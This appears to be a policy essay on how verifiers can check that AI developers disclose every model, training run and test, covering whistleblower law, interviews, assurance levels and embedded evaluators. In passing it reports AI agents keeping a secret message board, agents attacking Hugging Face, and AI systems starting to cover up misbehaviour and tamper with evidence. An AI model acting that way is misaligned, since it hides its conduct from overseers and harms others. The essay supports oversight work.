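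The EU's AI Office opened an online reporting tool at the end of November 2025. *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool* (Pingen, 2026) lists employees, contractors, shareholders and members of management bodies among the people who can use it. They can stay anonymous and still answer the AI Office's follow-up questions through a secure inbox, according to the European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool*. This is an advantage over an anonymous letter, because a first report often lacks a date or file name that the verifier needs.

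Creatives Unite's *Commission launches Whistleblower Tool for AI Act* quotes the Commission's warning that the law did not yet protect people who used the tool from retaliation if they broke a confidentiality agreement. The Commission said the EU's Whistleblower Directive would cover such reports from 2 August 2026.

The United States has no equivalent federal law. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025, but it was still pending on 5 November 2026, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). Grassley had tried to pass it by unanimous consent in late September. In June, he and Senator Chris Coons had also proposed nearly identical text as an amendment to the annual defence bill, but that bill's future was uncertain by mid-November, according to Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And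 The National Security Outlook* (2026).

| | SB 53 | EU | US federal bill (not yet law) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who | Employees responsible for the risk of critical safety incidents | Anyone with a professional connection to the provider can use the tool | Current and former employees, and independent contractors |
| What they can report | Danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the transparency rules | Suspected breaches of the AI Act | Security weaknesses, breaches of federal law, and failure to respond properly to a specific danger |
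| To whom | The attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a covered colleague with power to investigate | The AI Office | Congress, the Justice Department or their employer |
| Protection | Court orders and legal fees | The Whistleblower Directive | The job back and double the lost pay |

The recipients and remedies in the last column come from Legisletter's *S. 1792*, a summary of the bill.

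### Who is left out

SB 53's definition of a covered employee leaves out contractors, such as staff of an outside company that runs hacking tests for the developer, and doesn't mention former employees. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments narrowed who was eligible and weakened safeguards that critics had wanted.

Most of the people who could notice a hidden training run are also outside the definition. An engineer who manages storage or orders chips is not normally responsible for critical safety incidents. Under SB 53, such staff keep their existing rights under section 1102.5 of California's Labor Code to report violations of the law. But California doesn't require developers to list their unreleased models, so leaving a model out of a voluntary declaration may not be a violation, and an engineer who reported the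 omission could have no clear protection.

Even safety staff may struggle to show that a danger meets the law's definition. Anyone at OpenAI who reported the agents' secret message board in May 2026 would have needed reasonable cause to believe that it could lead to harm on the catastrophic scale the law requires, which even the Hugging Face attack did not reach. In *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) consider an employee who foresaw the attack and warned a government body, and say it is unclear whether current law would protect that employee. They prefer the federal bill's test, a "substantial and specific" danger, because it doesn't require a catastrophe.

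SB 53's list of recipients excludes journalists and private auditors. An auditor working under contract should therefore ask the developer to promise in writing not to punish anyone, including contractors and former staff, for speaking to the audit team.

In Europe, more people can use the reporting channel, but only for suspected breaches of the AI Act. Lawyers disagree about whether the Act applies to models that a company uses only in-house, so an employee who reports such a model can't be sure the company had to declare it.

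Federal legislation could also weaken the state protections. Senators were discussing a measure that would stop states from enforcing their own laws on certain AI risks, according to Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026). SB 53 does not apply where federal law overrides it, so the wording of the measure would determine whether SB 53's whistleblower rules survive.

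### The chance that someone speaks up

Suppose k people know that the developer left something out, and each has a probability p of reporting it during the year. If they decide independently, the probability of at least one report is

1 − (1 − p)^k.

If each person who knows a secret independently has a 2% chance of reporting it (an invented figure), the chance of at least one report is 64% when 50 people know and 10% when five do. A developer can therefore protect a secret much better by telling fewer people. For a 90% chance of a report, 114 people would have to know.

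Only people who know both that the item exists and that it is missing from the declaration count towards k. If 200 people trained Heron but only five of them have seen Annex B, k is five. A page where staff can search the declaration could raise k to 200, and the formula would then give a 98% chance of a report.

Compartmentalisation, telling each team only what it needs for its own task, lowers k further. The data team might believe it is preparing an experiment, while the people who run the chips see only a job number. The developer can also choose loyal people for the few roles that require knowing everything. If five such people each have a 0.5% chance of reporting, the chance that at least one reports is only about 2.5%.

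The formula also assumes that each person decides independently whether to report. Colleagues are often loyal to the same company, own the same kind of shares and have seen the same person lose a job. Suppose there is a 50% chance that such pressures silence everyone, and that otherwise each person has a 4% chance of reporting. Each person's average chance of reporting is still 2%, but the chance that at least one person reports can't exceed 50%, however many people could do so.

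| People who know | Independent decisions | Shared pressure |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 5 | 10% | 9% |
| 50 | 64% | 44% |
| 287 (the number of GPT-4 contributors) | 99.7% | 50% |

When staff are under shared pressure to stay silent, the chance that anyone reports can never exceed 50%, however many people know. A verifier who relies on the size of a project and ignores the mood in the company may therefore be far too confident that someone would speak up.

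Baker and colleagues warn that if AI automates more of the engineering, developers will need fewer staff, which would leave fewer witnesses and make whistleblower programmes and interviews less effective. They expect some people to remain, such as managers, data centre workers and those who oversee the AI systems.

### Evidence from corporate fraud

Nobody has measured p for AI companies, but economists have studied how frauds come to light. Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2010), in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, examined all reported fraud cases in large American companies between 1996 and 2004. They found that employees, the media and industry regulators played an important part in detection, which did not rely on the usual monitors, namely investors, auditors and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates financial markets.

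In Business Ethics' *Who Detects Corporate Fraud?* (2010), 64 of 216 cases came to light through the company's own governance and 152 through other sources, which in this study include employees.

| Who exposed the fraud | Share |
|---|---:|
| Employees | 17% |
| Short sellers, who profit when a share price falls | 15% |
| Analysts | 14% |
| Media | 13% |
| Industry regulators | 13% |
| Auditors | 11% |
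| SEC | 7% |
| Clients or competitors | 5% |
| Shareholders | 3% |
| A law firm | 3% |

The shares add up to about 100%, so they seem to refer to the 152 cases. If so, employees exposed about 26 frauds, or 12% of all 216. Employees were the largest single group, but a verifier who waited for one to come forward would have missed most of the frauds.

The study includes only frauds that somebody exposed, so it can't show how likely an employee is to report one. If there were 500 more frauds that nobody exposed, the percentages in the table would be the same. A verifier therefore can't use 17% as p, or as the chance that a hidden model will be exposed.

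Fewer people would probably expose a hidden model than a fraud of similar size. Short sellers and analysts can make money by studying a listed company's accounts, but an undeclared checkpoint may never affect those accounts. Fraud is also illegal, whereas leaving a model out of a declaration may not be.

Whistleblowing would probably harm employees' careers at AI developers too. In cases where a named employee provided the information, 82% of those employees alleged that they had lost their job, resigned under pressure or seen their duties change significantly. Many said they would not do it again. These were the employees' own claims, and those who suffered may have been more willing to talk about it. Even so, colleagues who watched such a case would have good reason to keep quiet.

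Money can also encourage people to report. In an earlier draft, Dyck and colleagues found that financial rewards for exposing frauds against the government influenced detection without increasing frivolous lawsuits. The SEC also has a reward programme, but the federal AI bill offers no rewards. Even a fairly small effect could matter to a verifier. If a reward raised each person's chance of reporting from 2% to 5%, the chance of at least one report from 50 informed and independent people would rise from 64% to 92%. With five people, it would be only 23%.

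### What AI staff have disclosed so far

The best-known dispute was over the terms on which staff left OpenAI. In 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher there, refused to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. Sayidali and colleagues report that his refusal put nearly $2 million of his shares at risk, and that OpenAI backed down after press coverage. That June, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind complained in an open letter that confidentiality agreements stopped them from voicing concerns, and that ordinary whistleblower laws did not help because the risks they feared were not yet illegal.

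The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act* says that companies' alleged use of restrictive severance and confidentiality terms discourages current and former staff from coming forward. A verifier can ask for every exit agreement the developer used during the period, including individually negotiated ones, and look for terms that would stop someone from speaking to a regulator.

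In January 2026 OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive weeks after she objected to a product launch and raised concerns about child safety. The company said she had discriminated against a male employee and that her objections had nothing to do with the dismissal. She denies the accusation. Outsiders can't tell who is right, but Sayidali and colleagues argue that this uncertainty is itself a warning to everyone still at the company.

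In September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, partly because, he said, people building AI sincerely believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. His resignation received a lot of attention, but the reason he gave was a general warning about AI, not a report of an undisclosed model, training run or test result.

| Disclosure | What a verifier could search for |
|---|---|
| Exit terms at OpenAI, 2024 | The agreements themselves |
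| Open letter, 2024 | Confidentiality terms at OpenAI and Google DeepMind |
| Objections before the OpenAI dismissal, 2026 | Internal messages and reviews about one known product |
| Coxon's resignation, 2026 | Nothing specific |
| Reported staff warnings about unreleased models, November 2026 | Models more powerful than the public ones, but without names or dates |

An informal tip to OpenAI director Tasha McCauley about Microsoft's early test of GPT-4 in India came closer to exposing something undisclosed. It concerned a specific deployment she could ask about, and she apparently learned of the test only because someone told her.

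General warnings still have some value. If several people leave the same team within a few months, the verifier may interview that team first. But a warning about AI as a whole should hardly change the verifier's estimate of how likely it is that this developer's list of models is incomplete.

SB 53 requires developers to tell covered employees about their rights, either through workplace notices or in writing every year. It does not require them to publish their internal reporting procedures, so the verifier should ask for those too. The quarterly reports to directors are even more useful, because they should include the complaints and the company's response. If an employee reported an unlisted model in October and the January declaration still omits it, these reports should show that the directors had been told.

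### Interviewing staff

If verifiers wait for whistleblowers, the person with the most to lose has to act first. Baker and colleagues propose regular in-person meetings between employees and verifiers, partly to stop employers from suppressing reports. If many employees attend these meetings routinely, one who reveals something will not stand out.

In a structured interview, the verifier asks everyone the same questions and compares the answers. The verifier could interview staff of the invented developer separately, without a manager present, and ask each of them:

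1. Which training runs did you work on between 1 October and 31 December?
2. Which models did you use that customers could not?
3. Which tests did your team stop, repeat or cancel?
4. Did anyone ask you to rename, move or delete a record?

The verifier then looks for each answer in the annexes. These questions work even if the employee has never heard of the declaration, because an engineer who doesn't know that Heron is secret can reveal the omission just by mentioning it.

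The verifier, not the developer, should choose whom to interview, using payroll records or building passes, because a developer would probably offer the staff it trusts most. Suppose the developer has 2,000 technical staff, 50 of whom know about Heron. A random sample of 60 has a 79% chance of including at least one of the 50. If each of them has only a 50% chance of revealing the model, the chance of detecting it falls to about 53%. If only five people know about Heron, the chance of interviewing any of them is 14%.

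Random selection can therefore miss a small secret team. The verifier could also interview people whose jobs make them likely to know about such a team, such as those who approve large chip bookings or move large files. It should also include electricians, cleaners and contractors, since a developer that briefs its researchers carefully may forget to brief them.

Interviewees can also agree on a false story in advance. Baker and colleagues expect some to struggle to tell it convincingly, but concede that how well interviews work depends on how well people can lie. Asking for details makes lying harder. Two people who invented a harmless purpose for the same project may disagree about when it began, who ran it or why it needed so many chips. But honest people also misremember dates, so the verifier should check a contradiction against the records before treating it as a sign of deception.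 Baker and colleagues say better lie detectors could in theory help, but they do not recommend developing them because they could be abused.

Companies will want to limit the questions to protect their secrets, and Baker and colleagues accept a narrow scope that both sides agree on beforehand. METR worked under similar limits when it questioned OpenAI's researchers. For a check on completeness, the agreed scope must at least cover whether other models, runs or tests exist, but the interviewer doesn't need to know how any of them work.

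### Leaks, false reports and silence

Encouraging staff to talk could spread dangerous information. Someone who reports a withheld test might attach the model's instructions for making a pathogen, or reveal where the company stores its weights. Baker and colleagues therefore recommend programmes that are narrow in scope and keep reports out of the public domain. The verifier usually needs only the test's number, date and owner to start, and can read the dangerous parts later on the company's premises. A confidential channel reduces this risk, but it also lets officials ignore a report without anyone else knowing. The AI Office's tool at least lets the person who made a report follow what happens to it.

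Some reports will be wrong. An employee may report a model that the developer declared under a different code name, and an angry former employee or a competitor may invent one. The verifier can check most specific claims easily by comparing a file's fingerprint with the declaration or by asking a supplier for one invoice. Vague accusations take longer to investigate and are less likely to reveal a real omission. The finding that rewards did not increase frivolous lawsuits is reassuring, but suing takes much more effort than filling in an anonymous form, so a reward for online reports might attract more false claims.

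Silence is harder to interpret. If the verifier initially sees a 10% chance that something is missing, a year without reports lowers it to 3.9% when 50 people know and each decides independently whether to report. Under shared pressure, it falls only to 5.9%, and with five informed people it falls only to about 9%. The verifier won't normally know which case applies, because it doesn't know how many people the developer would have told.

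From January 2027, California's attorney general must publish a yearly report on disclosures by covered employees, but only in anonymised and aggregated form. A low total could mean that little went wrong, that few people qualify for protection, or that those who do are afraid to report. The verifier can learn more about a particular developer from an anonymous survey that asks staff whether they know how to report an omission, whether they have ever chosen not to report one, and what they think would happen to them if they did.

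## Combining the evidence and wording the conclusion

A verifier who has matched records, traced payments and interviewed staff has to turn several results into one conclusion. Suppose the invented developer did train Heron, the undeclared model from the previous section, with 10^26 operations on rented chips. Matching the company's records would miss such a run 30% of the time, tracing payments 40% and interviewing staff 50% (all three figures are invented). If the tests fail independently, the chance that they all miss it is

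0.3 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 6%.

Tests often fail for the same reason, though. Suppose that one cause defeats all three tests in 10% of cases, and that they fail independently in the other 90%. The chance of missing Heron is then

0.1 + 0.9 × 0.06 = 15.4%.

Adding a fourth test that misses half of such runs would lower this only to 12.7%, while reducing the probability of the common cause from 10% to 5% would lower it to 10.7%. The verifier should therefore look for whatever could defeat its existing tests before adding another.

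The most likely common cause is that one team controls every record. If the infrastructure team runs the job scheduler, manages the storage and books the rented chips, it can remove Heron from all three sets of records. It may also supply the staff list from which the verifier picks people to interview. A cloud provider's own bill or a landlord's list of building passes would provide evidence that the team doesn't control.

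A single problem can make several checks fail. If the agreed scope leaves out a subsidiary, every test will skip it. Whistleblowing and interviews would both fail if staff were afraid to talk, even though Baker and colleagues describe their six layers of verification as largely independent.

AI can also cause errors in several sources of evidence at once. If a verifier uses one model to review logs, transcripts and interview notes, the model may make the same mistake in all of them. Models may also tamper with the evidence. METR warned in October 2026 that AI systems are starting to cover up misbehaviour, and argued that companies should treat the tools that record misbehaviour as critical to security.

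Nobody has measured how often all three tests miss the same omission. Planting 20 fictitious omissions would help the verifier estimate this rate, but only roughly. All three tests would be expected to miss about one of the 20 if the true rate were 6%, and about three if it were 15%. Chance alone could easily produce that difference, so the verifier should report the rate as a range.

### Four levels of assurance

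In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues proposed AI Assurance Levels, which specify how much an auditor has to take on trust.

| Level | Typical access | What the auditor still assumes | When feasible, as estimated in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | One system, mostly through an API, for a few weeks or months | The company's statements are largely true | Already |
| AAL-2, moderate | Some model internals, sample logs, compute records and interviews, over months | The samples are representative and the company is not actively deceiving the auditor | Early to mid-2026 |
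| AAL-3, high | All models, processes and relevant staff, with continuous monitoring, over years | The monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Possibly early 2027 |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous access, tamper-evident logs, short-notice inspections and several separate audit teams | Nobody has a completely new method of evasion or an unknown way to break well-studied cryptography | Possibly late 2027 |

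The last two dates depended on significant investment beginning soon. Brundage and colleagues loosely estimate that an AAL-1 audit costs $300,000 to $600,000 and an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more, while the two higher levels could cost several million dollars a year.

Only AAL-4 is meant to rule out material deception, because at AAL-3 the auditor still trusts the monitoring system. A developer that had compromised the monitors, or bought chips altered at the factory, could deceive an AAL-3 auditor for years. At AAL-4, auditors take sample chips apart to look for tampering and hire people to attack the monitoring system. They also use several teams with no shared dependencies, so that a single cause is less likely to make them all fail.

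AAL-1 and AAL-2 audits cannot detect undisclosed training runs, but an AAL-2 audit can detect that a company picked its most favourable test results. An AAL-2 audit might therefore support a claim that a developer reported every planned test of a known model. A claim that there was no undeclared run above 10^26 operations needs AAL-3, and a claim that there were no small hidden runs needs AAL-4.

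Auditors can use record matching and interviews today, and may well find an undeclared model that way. But if they find nothing, they cannot certify that the list is complete. Even the sample conclusion for AAL-3, that compute accounting "confirms no undisclosed runs exceeding the agreed threshold", seems too strong, because the method is reliable only if the monitors work.

### How nuclear inspectors word their findings

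In 1991 the IAEA uncovered a hidden nuclear programme in Iraq. Part of it was at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad, on a site that inspectors regularly visited to check declared material.

South Africa joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1991, after years of enriching uranium without full inspections, and the IAEA had to check whether the country's first declaration covered everything it had produced. Inspectors reconstructed past output from the enrichment plants' operating records and compared it with the declared stock. In March 1993, before they had finished, the government disclosed that it had built and then dismantled six nuclear weapons. Later that year, the agency reported that past production was consistent with the declaration and that it had no indication the inventory was incomplete.

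A verifier who asks an AI company in 2027 about training runs from 2025 will depend on old operating records as heavily as the inspectors in South Africa did. South Africa had kept its records and let the inspectors go wherever they asked, but an AI company may have deleted its scheduler logs after 90 days.

In 1997 the IAEA's board approved the Model Additional Protocol, the fuller form of access mentioned in the first section. States that accept it declare much more of their nuclear industry, including uranium mines and some research that uses no nuclear material. Inspectors can also visit more places, often at 24 hours' notice, and take dust samples that may contain traces of undeclared work.

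For states where the agency has completed the wider evaluation, it first reports in its annual safeguards statement that inspectors found "no indication of undeclared nuclear material or activities". It then concludes from this finding that all nuclear material remained in peaceful activities. Readers can therefore tell the observation from the judgement.

### Writing the opinion

Saying "we found no omission" reports the result of a search, which is a weaker claim than saying the company omitted nothing. Financial auditors make a related distinction between limited and reasonable assurance. In a limited-assurance report, they write that nothing came to their attention to suggest that a statement is wrong. Reasonable assurance takes more work and lets them state that, in their opinion, the statement is right in all important respects. Neither is a guarantee, and a search that would miss 15%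 of large hidden runs supports only the limited-assurance wording.

A limited-assurance opinion on the invented developer might read (all the figures are invented):

> We examined whether the declaration for 1 October to 31 December 2026 left out any training run of 10^26 operations or more, or any model in use, based on evidence we received by 12 February 2027. The declaration left out one fine-tuned model, which 40 members of staff used for three weeks. The company has now added it. Nothing else came to our attention to suggest that the declaration is incomplete. We designed our search to detect training runs of at least 10^26 operations, and a run of 10^26 operations takes 69 million chip-hours. At the sites in Annex C, 9 million chip-hours remain unexplained, with a margin of error of 20 million. We estimate that we had an 85% chance of finding a run of this size on undeclared rented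 chips. We could have missed smaller runs and runs spread over several quarters. We did not test whether the company withheld safety findings, and we did not read private messages. We relied on the company's word for its staff list and for the contracts of its foreign subsidiaries. We do not offer this opinion as a description of the company's current models after 31 March 2027, or after the company starts to use a site outside Annex C, if that is earlier.

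The 85% falls short of the 90% that the first section called a good result, and the opinion should not round it up.

A run spread evenly over four quarters would use only about 17 million chip-hours in each, which is within the margin of error, so the verifier should also draw up a balance for the whole year.

The last paragraph follows Brundage and colleagues' recommendation that findings lapse when their key assumptions no longer hold. In April, the finding about the last quarter of 2026 becomes a poor guide to what the company is doing, even if it is still true of that quarter.

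Some published reviews already contain parts of such an opinion. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) states the exact dates it covers and whether companies removed anything important to its conclusions. In an earlier review of an Anthropic risk report, METR (2025) tried to mark every conclusion that depended on non-public evidence, such as written answers and interviews. When a later Anthropic report changed, METR (2026) published its original review alongside an updated one, with an appendix on the differences.

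### Following up an unexplained gap

In the earlier example, the cloud provider billed the developer for 76 million chip-hours that were missing from its declaration. The verifier could respond in steps:

1. Check its own arithmetic, then ask for a written explanation within ten working days.
2. Compare the explanation with a record that the developer does not control, such as the provider's power readings.
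3. If they disagree, interview the people who booked the chips and rerun some of the work.
4. If the gap remains, publish its size in the opinion and tell the regulator that it is large enough to hide a reportable run.

The developer should see the draft before publication. Brundage and colleagues recommend giving companies a structured chance to correct factual errors but no influence over the conclusions. If the two sides still disagree, the verifier can print the developer's reply next to the finding.

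A refusal to provide evidence is harder to interpret, because honest developers also have reasons to protect customers' data and trade secrets. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the developer is hiding something, and that developers with something to hide refuse a request 40% of the time. If honest developers refuse it 30% of the time, a refusal raises the chance of concealment only to 13%. If honest developers refuse it 5% of the time, the chance rises to 47%. The verifier should therefore first offer a safer way to comply, such as reading the file on the developer's premises. Honest developers then have less reason to refuse, so a refusal is much stronger evidence of concealment.

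Financial auditors who cannot get enough evidence qualify their opinion or decline to give one. Brundage and colleagues go further and want auditors to draw adverse inferences from a refusal that lacks adequate justification, with disputes going to arbitration. Baker and colleagues note that a refusal could itself breach procedure, and that verifiers could also presume the underlying rule was violated, as in nuclear non-proliferation.

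That presumption seems fair only if the request was within the agreed scope, the verifier offered a secure alternative, and an arbiter rejected the developer's reasons for refusing. Even then, the opinion should state that the developer refused and that nobody found a hidden model.

### What a penalty has to outweigh

Suppose the law required the invented developer to list Heron, and that listing it would delay a product and cost $20 million. With an 85% chance of discovery and California's maximum fine of $1 million, the expected fine for leaving Heron out is

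0.85 × $1 million = $850,000.

The developer would still gain about $19 million. To remove that gain, the fine would have to be at least $23.5 million ($20 million / 0.85). For a developer with a turnover of $10 billion, the EU's maximum fine of 3% would be $300 million, which would outweigh the benefit even with a 7% chance of discovery.

This calculation assumes that discovery always leads to the maximum fine, which is unlikely. It also ignores lawsuits, lost customers and harm to the company's reputation, any of which may cost more than the fine. A very large fine can discourage companies from reporting their own omissions, as in the chemical industry before its amnesty, so the fine should be much smaller when they do.

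### Evaluators inside the company

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic committed to embedded evaluators, outside researchers who work inside the company with roughly the same access as an employee. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, then promised the same.

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests on a finished model could not have caught the problems behind the Hugging Face attack, which arose much earlier in development. It is also harder to hide a project from an evaluator who is on site every day than from one who visits for one week a year.

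Anthropic had put its promise into practice by mid-October. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings, but it can demand redactions in narrow categories, which METR can publicly challenge. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* adds that METR staff who work with Anthropic on other projects cannot see the embedded team's work.

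OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations on 16 November, in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

| Company | Evaluator | Subject | Important limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | METR | Risks, incidents and company practices | No customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture |
| OpenAI | Apollo Research | Whether models try to subvert safeguards, and whether anyone would notice | Needs OpenAI's involvement before substantive talks with staff who are not pre-approved |
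| OpenAI | METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Covers one run, with a second assessment still under discussion |
| OpenAI | Transluce | The quality of alignment tests after training | Cannot publish results on internal-only models |
| OpenAI | Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says the group will have six people at OpenAI for four months. Transluce will have six weeks from early December. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* acknowledges that its access is not comparable to an employee's. Transluce can ask for more access, and will report what it requested and whether OpenAI agreed. OpenAI's board committee on safety will receive the full findings, including those on internal-only models.

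Critics argue that OpenAI has not kept Altman's promise. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, objecting that no assessor can read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for such work, that assessors can ask to speak to other staff, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with them. Mother Jones, whose parent organisation has sued OpenAI, objects in *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) to the company's control over what assessors investigate.

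For judging whether disclosure is complete, the choice of what to assess matters more than how many weeks the assessment lasts. All four OpenAI assessments begin with models, runs or tests that the company has agreed to show, and none is meant to find out whether others exist. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, none of them checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments either.

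Apollo Research also cannot publish what it learns from conversations with staff unless OpenAI formally confirms it or the team establishes it independently. This would apply if an engineer mentioned Heron, for example. Apollo Research could, however, disclose that OpenAI had declined to confirm something.

METR's team at Anthropic is much better placed to notice an omission, because it can look at the company's practices as a whole, and it can publish without permission. However, Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that Anthropic considers information about its compute and training commercially sensitive. A compute balance needs those figures, so METR might have to publish a conclusion that readers cannot check.

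Anthropic compares its embedded evaluators to the examiners that regulators place inside large banks, but admits the comparison is imperfect. Bank examiners work for a public authority with legal powers, whereas Anthropic and OpenAI choose their own evaluators. The two companies' arrangements are closest to AAL-2, although METR's access at Anthropic has some features of AAL-3. Neither arrangement appears to include independent meters, a chip count or searches for undeclared sites.

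### Should verifiers concentrate on known risks?

A sceptic could accept all of this and conclude that verifiers should stop looking for hidden models. Even AAL-4 offers no absolute guarantee, and nobody can yet carry out such an audit. One year of AAL-3 costs as much as several AAL-1 audits of models that people already use. Most of the 2026 incidents involved models that their developers knew about but had tested or supervised badly. Better tests and quicker reading of transcripts would probably have prevented more harm than a search for secret data centres.

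This is a strong argument against spending most of the budget on the hardest searches. But a company may know of a risk that outsiders don't. Most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on an unreleased research model, which outsiders could not have put on a list of known risks. And if verifiers examine only declared models, a developer can avoid scrutiny of its most dangerous model by not declaring it.

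Lawmakers would also learn less. The Carnegie Endowment report by Ziosi and others describes SB 53 as a way to generate evidence for future AI policy. If companies decide which models that evidence covers, it will probably understate the risks.

Many checks for completeness are also cheap. Scanning storage for unlisted weights, numbering runs when they start and asking cloud providers to confirm their accounts need no new technology, and a verifier could do all three during an ordinary audit. These checks would catch forgotten models and make deliberate omissions riskier, though they would not rule out a well-hidden project. It makes sense to do them first, spend most of the remaining budget on testing the models they reveal, and pay for chip inspections or searches for secret sites only when an unexplained gap is large enough to hide a dangerous run.
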